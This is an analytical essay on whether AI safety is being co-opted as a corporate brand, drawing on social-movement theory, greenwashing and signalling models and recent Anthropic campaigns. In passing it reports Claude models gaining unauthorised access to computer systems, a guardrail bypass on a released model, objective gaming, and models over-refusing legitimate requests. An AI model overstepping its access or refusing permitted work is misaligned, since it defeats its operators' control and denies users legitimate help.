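# Co-optation Risks as AI Safety Becomes a Corporate and Consumer Brand

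## What co-optation means and how AI safety became a selling point

AI safety is the work of keeping artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, whether by accident, through misuse or because people lose control of it. Researchers, philosophers and campaigners started this work. Several companies that build the most capable systems now cite it to customers, recruits and investors as a reason to choose them over rivals. This has revived an old worry about co-optation, which happens when a movement gains recognition, or a place inside an institution, without winning the changes it sought. Supporters of organic farming and fair trade had the same worry when supermarkets began to stock their goods.

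On 9 July 2026 Anthropic, the company behind the AI assistant Claude, released a film called *There's Hope in Hard Questions*. It runs for 90 seconds and aired extensively during the World Cup, according to *Anthropic Asks Some Hard Questions* (2026), a note by STALKR, a firm that helped with research for the film. *Найновіша реклама Anthropic лякає людей* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes the images: a burning house, then still photographs of a crowd under facial recognition, a homeless person asleep in the street, rows of gravestones and workers in what looks like a mine. Unseen speakers ask whether anyone can trust AI, who will hit the brakes if necessary, and what work would mean if AI took almost all the jobs.

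Some critics thought the film was self-serving. Fast Company Middle East's *Advertising isn’t the answer to Anthropic’s hard questions* complained that Anthropic was casting itself as the good guy of AI. Сизов saw the film as a familiar kind of marketing, in which a brand names the harm its own industry does, accepts responsibility for it, and so looks like the firm best placed to prevent or repair it. On that reading, talk of AI risk had become a way to build the company's image. Other critics just thought it was bad advertising. Sam Altman, who runs Anthropic's main competitor, OpenAI, wrote that he had taken it for satire. Landymore (2026) stated the problem in a headline, *New Anthropic Ad Implies AI Could Kill Us All*. Gioino (2026), in *What Anthropic’s Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry’s painful lesson*, argued that airlines learned long ago that a company hurts itself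 more by voicing a fear about its product than by keeping quiet.

These complaints are in tension. If Gioino is right, Anthropic bought airtime to frighten its own customers, which is an odd way to profit from a cause. In the Italian commentary *Claude vende i dubbi sull’intelligenza artificiale*, Ferri (2026) wrote that fear had become a brand strategy, but that dropping the industry's usual boasts was still a brave choice.

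Anthropic's *Inviting hard questions* (2026), the post that accompanied the film, gives the company's reasons. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose, and it argued that it could not act in the public interest without understanding what the public hopes and fears. It had already surveyed 52,000 Americans and 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries. It also promised to track and publicly report what it does about the questions people send in, and to be clear about where it might fall short. In August its chief executive, Dario Amodei, added a defence, which Willison (2026) reproduced. Amodei agreed that the public's negative view of AI was a big problem, but he blamed decades of distrust of companies, governments and the technology industry more than warnings about risk. He doubted that a glitzy, upbeat campaign would fix that distrust.

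Viewers cannot check anything in the film itself, but outsiders can check the promise to report actions by later comparing the reports with events. Three weeks after the launch, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents, though a company might disclose such unwelcome news for many reasons. Whether the campaign amounts to co-optation depends on whose concerns it broadcast and what Anthropic does differently because of them.

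### Selznick's concept and Gamson's two tests

The sociologist Philip Selznick gave "co-optation" its scholarly sense in *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949), a study of the Tennessee Valley Authority, the federal agency that built dams and sold electricity in the American South. Selznick defined it as bringing outsiders into an organisation's leadership or policy-making to head off a threat to its stability or survival. An organisation can do this formally, by giving them visible posts and a share of the work while keeping the power, or informally, by yielding real influence to people strong enough to hurt it, usually without announcing it. The Authority informally co-opted the agricultural colleges and the established farm lobby, which shifted its farm and land policies towards their own interests.

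So the movement and the institution influenced each other, which people overlook when they use "co-optation" as though the institution always absorbs the movement. An AI company that hires its critics may neutralise them, but the critics may also change the company.

William Gamson's *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975) shifted attention from the organisation to its challengers. Gamson studied 53 American groups that had challenged established powers between 1800 and 1945 and applied two tests, which Giugni (1994) sets out in *The outcomes of social movements*. A group passed the test of acceptance if its antagonists came to treat it as a valid spokesman for legitimate interests. It passed the test of new advantages if the people it spoke for gained something during the challenge or in its aftermath. Together, the two tests give four possible outcomes. The examples below illustrate these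 outcomes and are not Gamson's own classifications.

| | Beneficiaries gain new advantages | Beneficiaries gain nothing new |
|---|---|---|
| **Antagonists accept the group** | Full response: in 1937 United States Steel recognised the steelworkers' union and granted a wage rise and a forty-hour week | Co-optation: the Indigenous Australian movement took part in government institutions and lost force as a challenger |
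| **Antagonists do not accept the group** | Pre-emption: Congress created old-age benefits in 1935 while the Roosevelt administration resisted the Townsend pension movement | Collapse: the American Railway Union lost the Pullman strike of 1894 and soon dissolved |

The Townsend Plan, which began in California in 1934, campaigned for a generous pension for the elderly. Its first bill in Congress dismayed the Roosevelt administration, which was then trying to pass its own Social Security Act, according to Capitol Weekly's *The Townsend Plan* (2024). The elderly did gain from the 1935 Act. Amenta and Elliott note that it set up a programme called Old Age Assistance, that every state had adopted old-age assistance legislation by 1937, and that many states paid generous pensions. Yet the case does not fit its category neatly. More than a hundred members of Congress had joined a Townsend caucus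 by the late 1930s, so the movement did win considerable acceptance. Roosevelt had also set officials to work on social insurance while the movement was still small, so it is hard to say how much of the gain the movement caused.

The Australian case comes from *Consciousness or Co-optation*, Smith Stegen's dissertation comparing it with the Indigenous movement in Ecuador. Smith Stegen found that participation in institutions led to the co-optation of the Australian movement, while the Ecuadorian movement escaped it. The cell is again only a rough fit, since Australia's parliament passed a law on native title to land in 1993. The table works best as a pair of questions, because most real movements win some of what they want.

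Giugni reports that Gamson's critics also objected that a group's success may depend on outside forces or on the fate of other groups, and that Gamson did not separate objective success from a group's own sense of it. Giugni adds that Gamson hardly used the fourfold scheme in the statistical work and mostly treated acceptance and new advantages separately. That separation is probably the most useful idea to apply to AI. A seat on an advisory board, a safety team with a budget or a friendly mention in an advertisement is evidence of acceptance, but even many of these together would not show that anyone is safer.

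The analogy with Gamson's groups is also imperfect, because those groups had to win over their opponents, while some founders of AI companies came from the safety field themselves. Accepting it required no concession from them, so the first test, acceptance, is almost too easy to pass.

### How absorption proceeds, step by step

Gamson's tests apply to the end of a struggle. In *A Stage Model of Social Movement Co-optation*, Coy and Hedeen (2005) tried to describe how a movement becomes co-opted, using community mediation in the United States as their case. The movement began in the late 1970s among people who found the formal courts costly, slow and unresponsive to local needs. They wanted neutral volunteers to help people settle disputes by agreement. They also wanted social justice, training for ordinary residents and local control over how a community handles its conflicts. Over the next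 quarter-century, the movement grew closer to the court system it had meant to replace. The model divides this process into four stages, outlined below.

1. An established institution takes an interest. Advocates opened neighbourhood centres where trained volunteers helped people settle their own quarrels. Judges with crowded dockets saw a use for such places, and the federal Justice Department paid for trial centres in three cities.
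2. It borrows the movement's words and methods. Courts started mediation programmes of their own and described them in the movement's vocabulary, even where a judge could order both sides to attend.
3. It draws in the movement's people, and their goals shift. Centres came to rely on courts for cases and money. Their staff then had reason to count what courts count, chiefly cases closed and agreements signed. Training residents brought in neither.
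4. It sets the rules, and the movement has to respond. Courts and legislatures laid down who could mediate and how, sometimes in ways that favoured professionals over volunteers, and activists had to choose between complying, bargaining and withdrawing.

Coy and Hedeen make modest claims for the model. They found "various degrees of co-optation" in community mediation, and they suggest that people who study other movements may find all or part of the model useful. One stage does not necessarily lead to the next. Each step also had benefits, since court referrals let a centre help more people and training rules can protect the public from bad mediators.

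The change of goals in the third stage is a better sign of co-optation in AI than the borrowing of words, which attracts most of the comment because it is the easiest step to see. If a company hires fifty safety researchers and then judges them by how smoothly products reach the market, their goals have shifted in much the way the mediators' did. If those researchers can still delay a release, the company has absorbed them but has not, so far, changed their goals.

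### Institutionalisation, decoupling and the problem with counting

Institutionalisation means that a movement's demands become routine rules, jobs and organisations, with or without loss of substance. Scholars sometimes confuse this with co-optation. *Power Relations across Organizations and Fields* (2021) traces the two terms to different books by Selznick, co-optation to the 1949 study and institutionalisation to *Leadership in Administration* (1957). In the 1957 book, an organisation becomes an institution once people value it for its own sake and not just as a tool. A movement can be institutionalised without being defeated. Factory inspection, for example, began as a reformers' demand and became a civil-service job, which most people would consider a success for the reformers.

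Research on movements also supports distinguishing between taking part in an institution and being absorbed by it. Schneiberg (2013) describes work on movements that change systems gradually from within existing institutions, for example by spreading new practices or running private regulatory schemes. Smith Stegen distinguishes productive from counterproductive participation, and the contrast between Ecuador and Australia would make no sense if taking part always meant being absorbed.

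Growth and corporate adoption therefore don't show by themselves whether the movement is succeeding or being co-opted. The number of AI companies with a safety policy could double in a year because companies were doing what the movement asked, or just as easily because they had found that a policy is easy to adopt and quiets critics. To tell the cases apart, an observer has to know what the policies require, whether the requirements have become stricter or looser, and whether any company has given up something it wanted (a launch date, a customer, a model) because of them. People who allege co-optation need the same evidence, because money and advertising around a cause don't show betrayal any more than they show success.

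Decoupling is a gap between an organisation's stated policy and its practice, or between its practice and the intended result. John Meyer and Brian Rowan described the first gap in 1977, arguing that organisations adopt formal structures because respectable organisations are expected to have them, then carry on working much as before. Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell drew attention to the second in 2012. An AI company that promises to test each new model for dangerous abilities and then skips a test has the first gap. If it runs every test but the tests fail to detect the danger, it has the second, which is harder to notice from inside because it can arise without anyone being dishonest.

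Co-optation differs from both gaps. If a company fully carried out a safety policy that left out everything campaigners had asked for, that would be co-optation without decoupling. Safetywashing means presenting a company, product or research project as safer or more relevant to safety than it is, so it concerns the claim rather than what happens to the movement. One company can do all of these at once, but the evidence for each is different.

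### From research concern to sales argument

For most of its history, the field of AI safety had no product to sell. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) introduced a wide readership to the idea that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which Amodei co-wrote while at Google, turned part of that worry into research problems for engineers, such as how to stop a system from gaming the objective its designers gave it.

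Companies next used safety to appeal to investors, well before they used it in advertising. Amodei and other former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021 as a safety and research company. It raised $124 million that year in a round led by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had for years given money to research on catastrophic risk. Tallinn was closer to a patron of the safety movement than to a customer for its brand. It is harder to say the same of the investors who put $1 billion into Safe Superintelligence in 2024, when the company had no product and its founders said publicly that their business model would shield safety from short-term commercial pressure. By then, companies promising safety could raise money on a scale that no charity in the field could match.

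After the early investments, AI developers began publishing safety policies. In September 2023 Anthropic issued its Responsible Scaling Policy, an early frontier safety framework. In such a framework, a developer states which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their own versions, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 sixteen companies promised to do the same. AI safety, previously a concern raised in research papers, was now institutionalised within firms, with deadlines, job titles and people responsible for it.

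Advertising to the general public is recent. Axios' *Anthropic launches first brand campaign for Claude* (2025) dates it to September 2025, when the company began a multimillion-dollar campaign called "Keep thinking" across streaming services, newspapers and posters in a dozen cities. Anthropic had sold mostly to businesses and wanted to be better known in the consumer market, which OpenAI dominated. In February 2026 it bought a Super Bowl commercial promising that Claude would stay free of advertisements, just as OpenAI was preparing to carry them (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Scott Galloway on why that Anthropic Super Bowl ad got under Sam Altman’s skin*). The selling point was restraint, which is closely related to safety but commits the company to much less. The hard-questions film came five months later from the agency Mother, which had just won a Cannes Grand Prix for its work for Anthropic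 (Hall, 2026, *Mother’s new Anthropic ad*).

AI safety came to cover a wider range of concerns. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* dealt with accidents in machine-learning systems. Anthropic's post of July 2026 lists job loss, the devaluing of creative work, human agency and meaning, and AI in the wrong hands. These are serious concerns that survey respondents raised. But a company that promises to address every public worry about AI can show progress in many ways, and only some of them relate to what the early researchers feared.

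### What different people want from AI safety

People who talk about AI safety have different goals. Some want to prevent a catastrophe, such as an engineered pandemic or the loss of human control over advanced systems. Others want to protect people who use AI or are affected by its decisions today, for example from fraud or from chatbots that harm children. A third group wants to slow or stop AI development. Many people hold two of these goals, and some hold all three. But a company can satisfy one group while disappointing another, so a charge of co-optation means little unless the accuser says which goal has suffered.

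The division may also weaken the movement. Gamson found that groups with a single demand did better than groups with several, and that successful groups tended to avoid factional splits. Giugni describes two later re-analyses of the same data that supported the finding about factions. A third, by Jack Goldstone, found that organisation and tactics had no effect and that broad national crises determined when groups succeeded. If Goldstone was right, quarrels between the camps matter less than whether a crisis forces governments to act.

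People who want to prevent catastrophe judge safety work by how it affects decisions about dangerous models. For them, it would lose its substance if a company kept its tests but no result could delay a release, if the company raised the danger threshold each time a model came near it, or if safety research became work that mostly makes products more pleasant to use. Early thresholds were guesses, so better evidence may justify changing one. A series of changes is suspicious if they all make release easier and nobody outside the company can examine the reasons.

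People concerned with present users judge safety by harm to actual people. For them, safety would have lost its substance if companies published more policies and ran more advertisements while injuries, deceptions and wrongful decisions continued at the same rate, or if victims still had no effective way to complain and obtain redress. They particularly object to talk of catastrophe, which can make a company look serious and responsible while it neglects a fault in the product it sells now. This objection is fair only where neglect can be shown, since a large company can work on both catastrophic risks and present faults.

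People who want AI development slowed have the clearest measure of success and have achieved the least. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause training of the most powerful systems for six months, but no leading laboratory did so. The closest companies have come is a unilateral pause commitment, a promise to stop training or release if safeguards are inadequate, whatever competitors do. This camp would lose completely if companies withdrew such promises or kept them in terms so loose that no foreseeable event could trigger them. Even a safety framework that works exactly as written may work against this camp, because safeguards that reassure regulators and customers can lead a company to release a more powerful model sooner. People who want delay would consider that a defeat, though people worried about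 misuse might welcome it.

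## When a safety claim pays, whether or not it is true

Customers of an AI company usually cannot see whether it would hold back a dangerous model or how it treats the people its products harm, so they have to take its word. That makes AI safety largely a credence good, a product with some quality that buyers cannot check even after using it. In car repair, the usual example, the driver can tell that the car runs again but not whether it needed the new gearbox.

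Users can judge some parts of safety more easily than others. They notice when a chatbot insults them or refuses a harmless question, but they can't tell whether it would help a determined stranger make a weapon or whether the company ran its tests properly. A year without a catastrophe isn't proof of care either, since the company may have been lucky. Much of the harm would also fall on people who never bought anything, so even a perfectly informed customer might decline to pay to prevent it.

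Sellers have often exploited such gaps. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025), a paper on how companies bill for language models, cites carmakers that falsified emissions data and tobacco companies that manipulated scientific studies for decades. *AI Washing and the Erosion of Digital Legitimacy* (Elsayed, 2026) describes an AI version, in which a firm publishes an ethics pledge with no policy, board or audits behind it.

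*From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025) reports that in earlier experiments, letting buyers verify what a seller did often failed to keep the two sides trading. It also reports a simulation in which language models played both experts and customers, and no customer approached an expert. Most of the experts had set prices that made the cheap treatment more profitable, and the customers expected them to skimp.

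### When lying pays

A seller of a credence good can still convince buyers with a costly signal, an act that shows a quality because it would cost too much for sellers who lack it. The economist Michael Spence developed the idea in 1973 to explain how job applicants could use a degree to show ability if studying was harder for less able people. Suppose that a reputation for safety is worth 100 to any AI company, and that letting outside testers examine its models would cost a careful company 20, mostly in staff time, but a careless company 200, because it would have to fix or explain the faults they found. Only the careful company would gain by letting testers in, so buyers could infer that a company that does so is careful.

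An expensive film is a much weaker signal, because the agency charges both companies the same. For ordinary goods, lavish advertising can be a sign of quality, since a bad product loses the repeat customers who would have paid for the campaign. Buyers of a credence good never find out that the product was bad, so they keep buying it.

Most safety claims cost far less than giving outside testers access. If the reputation is still worth 100 and a false claim costs 5 to make, an undetected lie earns 95. If the lie is exposed, the company pays a penalty of 500 in fines, lawsuits or lost business. Lying is profitable at a 10% chance of detection, where the expected penalty is 50, but not at 30%, where it is 150. The break-even point is 95 divided by 500, or 19%.

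| Version of the example | Chance of detection at which lying stops paying |
|---|---|
| As above | 19% |
| The penalty is 1,000 | 9.5% |
| The penalty is 200 | 47.5% |
| A false claim costs 50 to make | 10% |
| Exposure also wipes out the reputation worth 100 | about 16% |

Safeguards against lying work by raising the chance of detection, the penalty, or both. Suppose a company gains 95 from a lie and faces a 10% chance of a penalty of 500, for an expected loss of 50. Raising only the chance to 15% brings the expected loss to 75, and raising only the penalty to 700 brings it to 70, so neither change deters the lie by itself. Together they bring it to 105, which is enough to deter it. Outside inspection mostly affects the chance of detection, and the law mostly affects the size of the penalty. A penalty below 95 would not deter the lie even if detection were certain.

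The numbers are invented, and the example assumes that the company can pay. A firm cannot lose more than it owns, and after a catastrophe there might be nobody left to collect from. For the worst harms, then, a large nominal penalty is probably less useful than a good chance of detecting the problem before release.

### How the threat of exposure can produce silence

Companies can usually mislead without lying. *Greenwash* (Lyon and Maxwell, 2011) treats greenwashing as telling only part of the truth. In one of its examples, Royal Caribbean advertised advanced wastewater treatment but had installed it on only 3 of its 26 cruise ships, the ones sailing in Alaska, where the law was strictest. In another, electric utilities in an American programme for reporting greenhouse gases reported reductions between 1995 and 2003 while their actual emissions rose, because the rules let them report successful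 projects and leave out the company's total. Utilities outside the programme reduced their emissions over the same years.

Their model has one company with two activities. Each activity is either an environmental success or a failure, and the manager may or may not learn which before reporting. The manager can withhold a result but cannot invent one. An activist investigates the company if it announces a success without reporting on both activities. The activist punishes the company if it hid a failure, but does not punish failure itself.

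A manager who knows of one success and one failure can publish both, only the success, or nothing. The choice depends first on the expected penalty divided by the most that the company could gain from hiding the failure. In the worked example, this ratio reaches 1 at a 19% chance of detection. Every company in this position publishes only the success when the ratio is zero, and none does when it is 1 or above, so exposure works in the sense that it stops greenwashing.

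The company's prior reputation determines what replaces it. Suppose a success is worth 1 and a failure 0, and the manager has an even chance of knowing each result. Outsiders value a company that publishes one success and one failure at 1. If its activities usually succeed 80% of the time, they value it at about 1.27 when it stays silent, because it may have nothing to report yet, so it stays silent. A company whose activities succeed half the time is worth only about 0.67 if silent, so it publishes both results. Stronger pressure therefore makes poor performers more open and can make good performers "clam up".

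The model's remedy is better internal measurement. If outsiders know that a company tracks its own results closely, they read silence as concealment. When the penalty is high enough to stop greenwashing and the manager has a 50% chance of knowing each result, companies with success rates above two-thirds keep quiet. If that chance rises to 90%, only companies with success rates above about 91% do. Lyon and Maxwell also found that managers in the model gain nothing from installing a system to track results, which gives governments a reason to encourage such systems.

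After the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill in 1989, the major oil companies doubled, on average, the space they gave to environmental matters in their annual reports. *Scrutiny, Norms, and Selective Disclosure*, which covered 4,750 public companies in 45 countries from 2004 to 2007, found that firms that did more environmental damage were less likely to disclose selectively, particularly in countries where they faced more scrutiny.

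An AI developer with a good name and mixed test results is in roughly the same position as the 80% company. Critics who want more disclosure should therefore attack it for hiding results and go easier on the failures it publishes. Lyon and Maxwell's activist never punishes both, but in practice people often do, and that gives a company one more reason to publish nothing.

### A seal that attracted the wrong websites

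Companies can also borrow credibility from a certifier. The American certifier TRUSTe sold privacy seals that websites displayed to reassure visitors. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, tested whether the sites with seals deserved more trust. Edelman compared TRUSTe's membership list with ratings from the company SiteAdvisor across roughly half a million popular sites. SiteAdvisor's software visited websites automatically, registered with a new email address to count the resulting junk mail, and installed downloads on a virtual computer to look for spyware.

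Of the 924 certified sites, 50 (5.4%) were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of uncertified sites. The gap persisted after Edelman controlled for traffic and type of site, and also among the more complicated sites, which had more ways to fail. A seal should raise a visitor's confidence only if good sites are more likely than bad ones to hold it, but here the bad sites were more than twice as likely to hold it. This is adverse selection, because a lax seal appeals most to sites that would otherwise look dubious.

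TRUSTe charged sites up to $7,999 a year and relied heavily on what they reported about themselves. It had revoked two certificates in ten years. Between 2003 and the time of the study, it received 3,416 complaints and concluded that none required a member to change anything. The share of untrustworthy members also seems to have risen as membership grew, from none of 28 in January 1998 to 3.4% of 1,554 in January 2006, though Edelman had to judge past members by their later behaviour.

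Edelman sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, and SiteAdvisor measured junk mail and spyware, which TRUSTe's privacy rules did not cover. TRUSTe replied that an accreditation programme will err towards rating companies as trustworthy, while SiteAdvisor sometimes erred the other way. TRUSTe also said that two of the four offenders Edelman had named were no longer members and that a third was on its list by mistake. These are fair points about individual sites, but they don't explain why a rival seal, BBBOnLine, did better. BBBOnLine investigated applicants more closely, and only 3 of its 287 sites failed, although that is too few to show statistically that its seal meant anything. It was slow to process applications and later closed the programme to new members.

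The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection agency, eventually filed a complaint against TRUSTe. The complaint behind its final order (FTC, 2015) alleged that between 2006 and 2013 TRUSTe had skipped more than 1,000 of the annual reviews it promised, and had misrepresented itself as a non-profit. TRUSTe settled without admitting wrongdoing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Regulators say Web privacy firm Truste deceived consumers* (2014). The company paid $200,000, or less than $200 for each missed review. In the terms of the worked example, detection took years and the penalty was small.

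### Does safety win customers?

The worked example assumes that a reputation for safety is worth having. The best consumer data come from *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026), a June 2026 survey of 1,999 American users of AI assistants by a researcher at the firm Profound. Among people who ranked both Claude and ChatGPT, 59% trusted Claude more. Among those who ranked both Claude and Google's Gemini, 66% trusted Claude more. Yet only 7% of users had Claude as their main assistant, compared with 58% for ChatGPT and 25% for Gemini.

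The trust does not come mainly from reputation either. Among people who had heard of Claude but did not use it, 41% placed it in their top three for trust; the equivalent figures were 54% for ChatGPT and 60% for Gemini. Among Claude's own users, the share was 76%. Zou concluded that challengers earn trust through use, though the survey can't rule out that people choose Claude because they already trust it. Either way, years of talk about safety had not given Claude a lead in trust among people who did not use it.

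Zou also asked respondents to choose between hypothetical plans with different prices and privacy terms. They would pay $11.20 a month to keep human reviewers out of their conversations, $6.46 to avoid sponsored answers and $2.97 to keep their conversations out of training. Price was the main reason for 38% of choices. The experiment did not measure what people would pay for protection against dangerous misuse. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) found that people who trusted AI more were more likely to pay something for an AI service, but trust did not predict how much they would pay.

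Opinion polls are more encouraging. Fast Company (2026) reported that two-thirds of Americans polled said technology companies have a responsibility to set limits on their AI products. But agreeing with that statement is easier than switching to another assistant.

A real test of consumer behaviour came at the end of February 2026, when the Pentagon dropped Anthropic for refusing to loosen its safeguards on military use of Claude, and OpenAI signed its own deal. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026) reported that Claude became the most downloaded app in the US the next day. Knop's *After dispute with Pentagon* cited figures from the analytics firm Sensor Tower showing Claude downloads up by as much as 51% and ChatGPT uninstalls up 295%. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that one-star reviews of ChatGPT in Apple's store rose by 775% that Saturday.

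These percentages cover a few days, and their baselines are not stated. Daniel McCarthy, a marketing professor quoted in *New Study Finds AI Assistant Market Isn’t Zero-Sum* (2026) from the University of Maryland's Smith School, said that OpenAI's active users stayed basically flat in the immediate aftermath while Anthropic's rose considerably. Claude's rise had also begun before the dispute. 9to5Mac noted that it first entered the American top ten on 13 February, after the Super Bowl campaign against advertisements in chatbots. The episode shows that a public stand on principle can bring in new users quickly, but it does not show that they came for safety or that they stayed.

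Business customers might care more, since a faulty model can get them sued. Gioino reported that Amodei told Fortune that putting safety first reassured corporate buyers that Anthropic's models were less risky than its competitors'. As chief executive, he has an incentive to believe this, and only independent purchasing data could confirm it. Zou's figures suggest that distribution matters at least as much. Microsoft's Copilot lost its trust comparisons with ChatGPT and Gemini, yet employers or schools provided 72% of its paid plans, a far larger share than for any other assistant in the survey.

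Customers feel the drawbacks of safeguards much more directly. When Anthropic released Fable and Mythos, its most capable models at the time, customers complained about how often they refused legitimate requests. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* reported that the updated versions would intervene 85% less often on medical and biological questions, and roughly 60% less often per session on cybersecurity for some users. At about the same time, OpenAI warned that safeguards on its Astra model might wrongly flag legitimate work and slow or stop it. Anthropic also replaced a requirement to store business customers' data for safety monitoring with a system that did not need to keep it. Consumers' desire for privacy also creates pressure against safeguards, since the human review they would pay most to avoid is one way to investigate misuse.

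When safeguards intervene less often, they may have become more accurate, which would benefit everyone, or they may be letting more dangerous requests through. Customers notice only that the refusals have stopped. Companies therefore face steady commercial pressure to reduce refusals, and no comparable group of customers demands more of the safety work that buyers cannot see.

### Mythos Preview and the Pentagon dispute as signals

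In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it was too dangerous for general release because of its skill at hacking. It gave selected organisations access to the model, and up to $100 million in usage credits, to help them secure their own software. Sceptics suspected a publicity stunt. Marcus's *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* quoted one who said that a powerful model nobody else could evaluate seemed overhyped.

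Outside testing found that Mythos Preview was not an ordinary model; if it had been, withholding it would have been an easy way to look both powerful and responsible. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, called the model a step up over previous frontier models. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen benchmarks and put it about seven months ahead of trend, with a plausible range of three to thirteen months. The lead was mostly in exploiting known flaws.

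Epoch AI was less sure that the model had become much better at finding new flaws. The number of serious vulnerabilities recorded at 21 organisations jumped after the launch, but so did spending on looking for them. In curl, a widely used and heavily audited program, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Anthropic had claimed a leap in both skills. It was right about the other one, but its claim about finding new flaws remains unproven.

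The model really was unusually capable, so Anthropic gave up sales by holding it back. How much it gave up is harder to say. The restriction lasted two months, and the company was already limiting customers' use because demand exceeded its computing capacity, so it might not have been able to serve a large new model to everyone. The restriction also brought it enormous attention. On balance, it was a moderately costly signal, and a less careful company with the same capacity shortage might have done something similar.

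Thompson (2026), in *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, sympathised with people who heard scaremongering for the sake of marketing, but accepted that the cautious release of Mythos was justified. In June, however, Anthropic released Fable, a version of Mythos with guardrails, to the public. Days later the American government ordered it to cut off access for all foreign nationals, apparently because someone had found a way around the guardrails. Anthropic complied by disabling both models for every customer, but disputed the order, arguing that the bypass was narrow and had exposed only minor flaws that other public models could also find.

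Thompson's explanation of why a company would sell a dangerous model, and fight a government that is restricting it, starts with money. AI laboratories lose tens of billions of dollars building models that cheaper rivals soon imitate, so they have strong reasons to sell their best work and to own the relationship with the user. In Thompson's view, Anthropic differs from the others in its sincere belief in its own commitment to safety, a belief that gives it licence to pursue its business aggressively and even to challenge the government.

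If Thompson is right, the worked example leaves out an important kind of company, because it assumes that a company knows whether its claim is true. A company that wrongly believes it is careful isn't lying and doesn't expect to be caught, so the threat of a penalty will not change its behaviour. Its sincerity is poor evidence that its safeguards work, and only someone who examines its models and decisions could discover the mistake.

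The Pentagon dispute is the better signal of the two. *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) valued the contract at up to $200 million. Anthropic could afford to lose that, as defence work made up perhaps 5% of its business, according to an estimate in Semafor's *Anthropic’s popularity surges amid Pentagon rift* (2026). But the Pentagon had also threatened to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which would have barred it from work with other defence contractors. The company refused before it could know how customers would react. A signal depends on the loss the company expected when it acted, so the later surge in downloads doesn't make the refusal a marketing exercise.

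The refusal showed that Anthropic would turn away a powerful customer over certain military uses, which a company that cared only about revenue probably would not have done. It did not show how well Anthropic tests for other dangers, or whether it would delay a model that its ordinary customers badly wanted. OpenAI's decision to sign is also weak evidence of carelessness, since it may have thought the terms were good enough.

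### Why airlines do not advertise safety

Airlines stopped competing publicly on safety decades ago. Gioino writes that by the 1930s, carriers followed unwritten rules against showing mountains, night flying, large bodies of water or maintenance work in advertisements, since any of these might make readers think of a crash. Pan Am broke the taboo in the 1980s by advertising its security during a wave of threats against transatlantic flights. In December 1988, a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland, killing 270 people. An aviation security expert told Gioino that the whole industry stopped using the word "safe" because of the disaster.

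Airlines adopted the taboo when flying was much more dangerous than it is now, to keep passengers from thinking about the danger. So although Gioino's case for keeping quiet may be sound marketing advice, the taboo did not begin as a mark of responsibility.

Airlines' silence about safety does little harm today because passengers don't depend on advertisements to judge it. Regulators certify aircraft and pilots, independent investigators publish the causes of crashes, and a carrier that fails inspection can lose the right to fly. AI companies face much less regulation, so if they all agreed to stop advertising safety, customers would lose a poor source of information and get nothing better. But customers might benefit indirectly, because a company has more reason to tell its rivals about a near-disaster when none of them will use it in a commercial. Since 1976, pilots in the United States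 have reported their mistakes confidentially to a system run by NASA, and the lessons go to every airline.

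## How the meaning and measurement of "safe" shift

A company can change what its safety claim refers to instead of lying or hiding bad results. Suppose it advertises a safety score that averages five tests, each marked out of 100. One test covers help with weapons, and the other four cover bias, rudeness, factual errors and needless refusals. Last year's model scored 90 on weapons and 70 on everything else, for an average of 74. This year's model scores 80 on all five, so its average is 80. The company can truthfully call it "our safest model yet", although it is more likely than last year's model to help with weapons.

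The company might have had an honest reason to weight the tests equally, since far more users get a rude answer than ask about nerve gas. But a customer who sees only the average can't tell what happened. Organic labels and AI companies' policies have also kept their names while their contents changed, but outsiders can compare the old text with the new, which they can't do when a word's everyday meaning changes.

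### Where the word "safetywashing" came from

People who worry about AI risk began using the word "safetywashing" on internet forums in 2022, on the model of "greenwashing". The writer who proposed it started with the example of an oil company that reportedly spent little on a two-acre butterfly reserve in California and many millions on television advertisements about it. The writer expected more people to exaggerate how much their projects helped as AI safety attracted more money and attention. The writer's AI example was a new company that planned to train AI to operate every piece of software through its programming interface, and called this the safest route to general intelligence. The writer guessed that the project did more harm than good, but admitted knowing nothing about the company beyond its website.

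In 2023 one writer listed ways a company could co-opt AI safety. It could choose whichever approach to safety was convenient, use "safety" to mean something easier, such as polite and unbiased answers, or publicise a safety team while giving it little power. The writer worried that this would confuse people about which problems mattered and reduce the incentive to do the expensive work.

One reader objected that safetywashing differs from greenwashing because outsiders can measure a factory's emissions or see how a farm treats its animals, whereas nobody knows the right approach to AI safety. That makes it hard to prove that a company is doing it wrong. The reader gave the example of a researcher who takes AI risk seriously but finds the arguments about human extinction weak, and so works on harms from present systems. This researcher could honestly claim to work on AI safety and still be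 accused of safetywashing. The reader feared that the word would be used to attack anyone with a different view of the problem. The writer accepted much of this, but doubted that the right approach to climate or humane farming was as settled as the reader implied.

The objection is strong when people disagree about methods, but much weaker when a company makes a factual claim, such as that it tested a model before release or that a safety team can delay a launch. An accuser who names a particular statement and the fact that contradicts it does not need to settle which approach to safety is right. Emissions are also less simple than the reader suggested, since the electric utilities reported successful projects while their total emissions rose.

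### Milder harms and new kinds of harm

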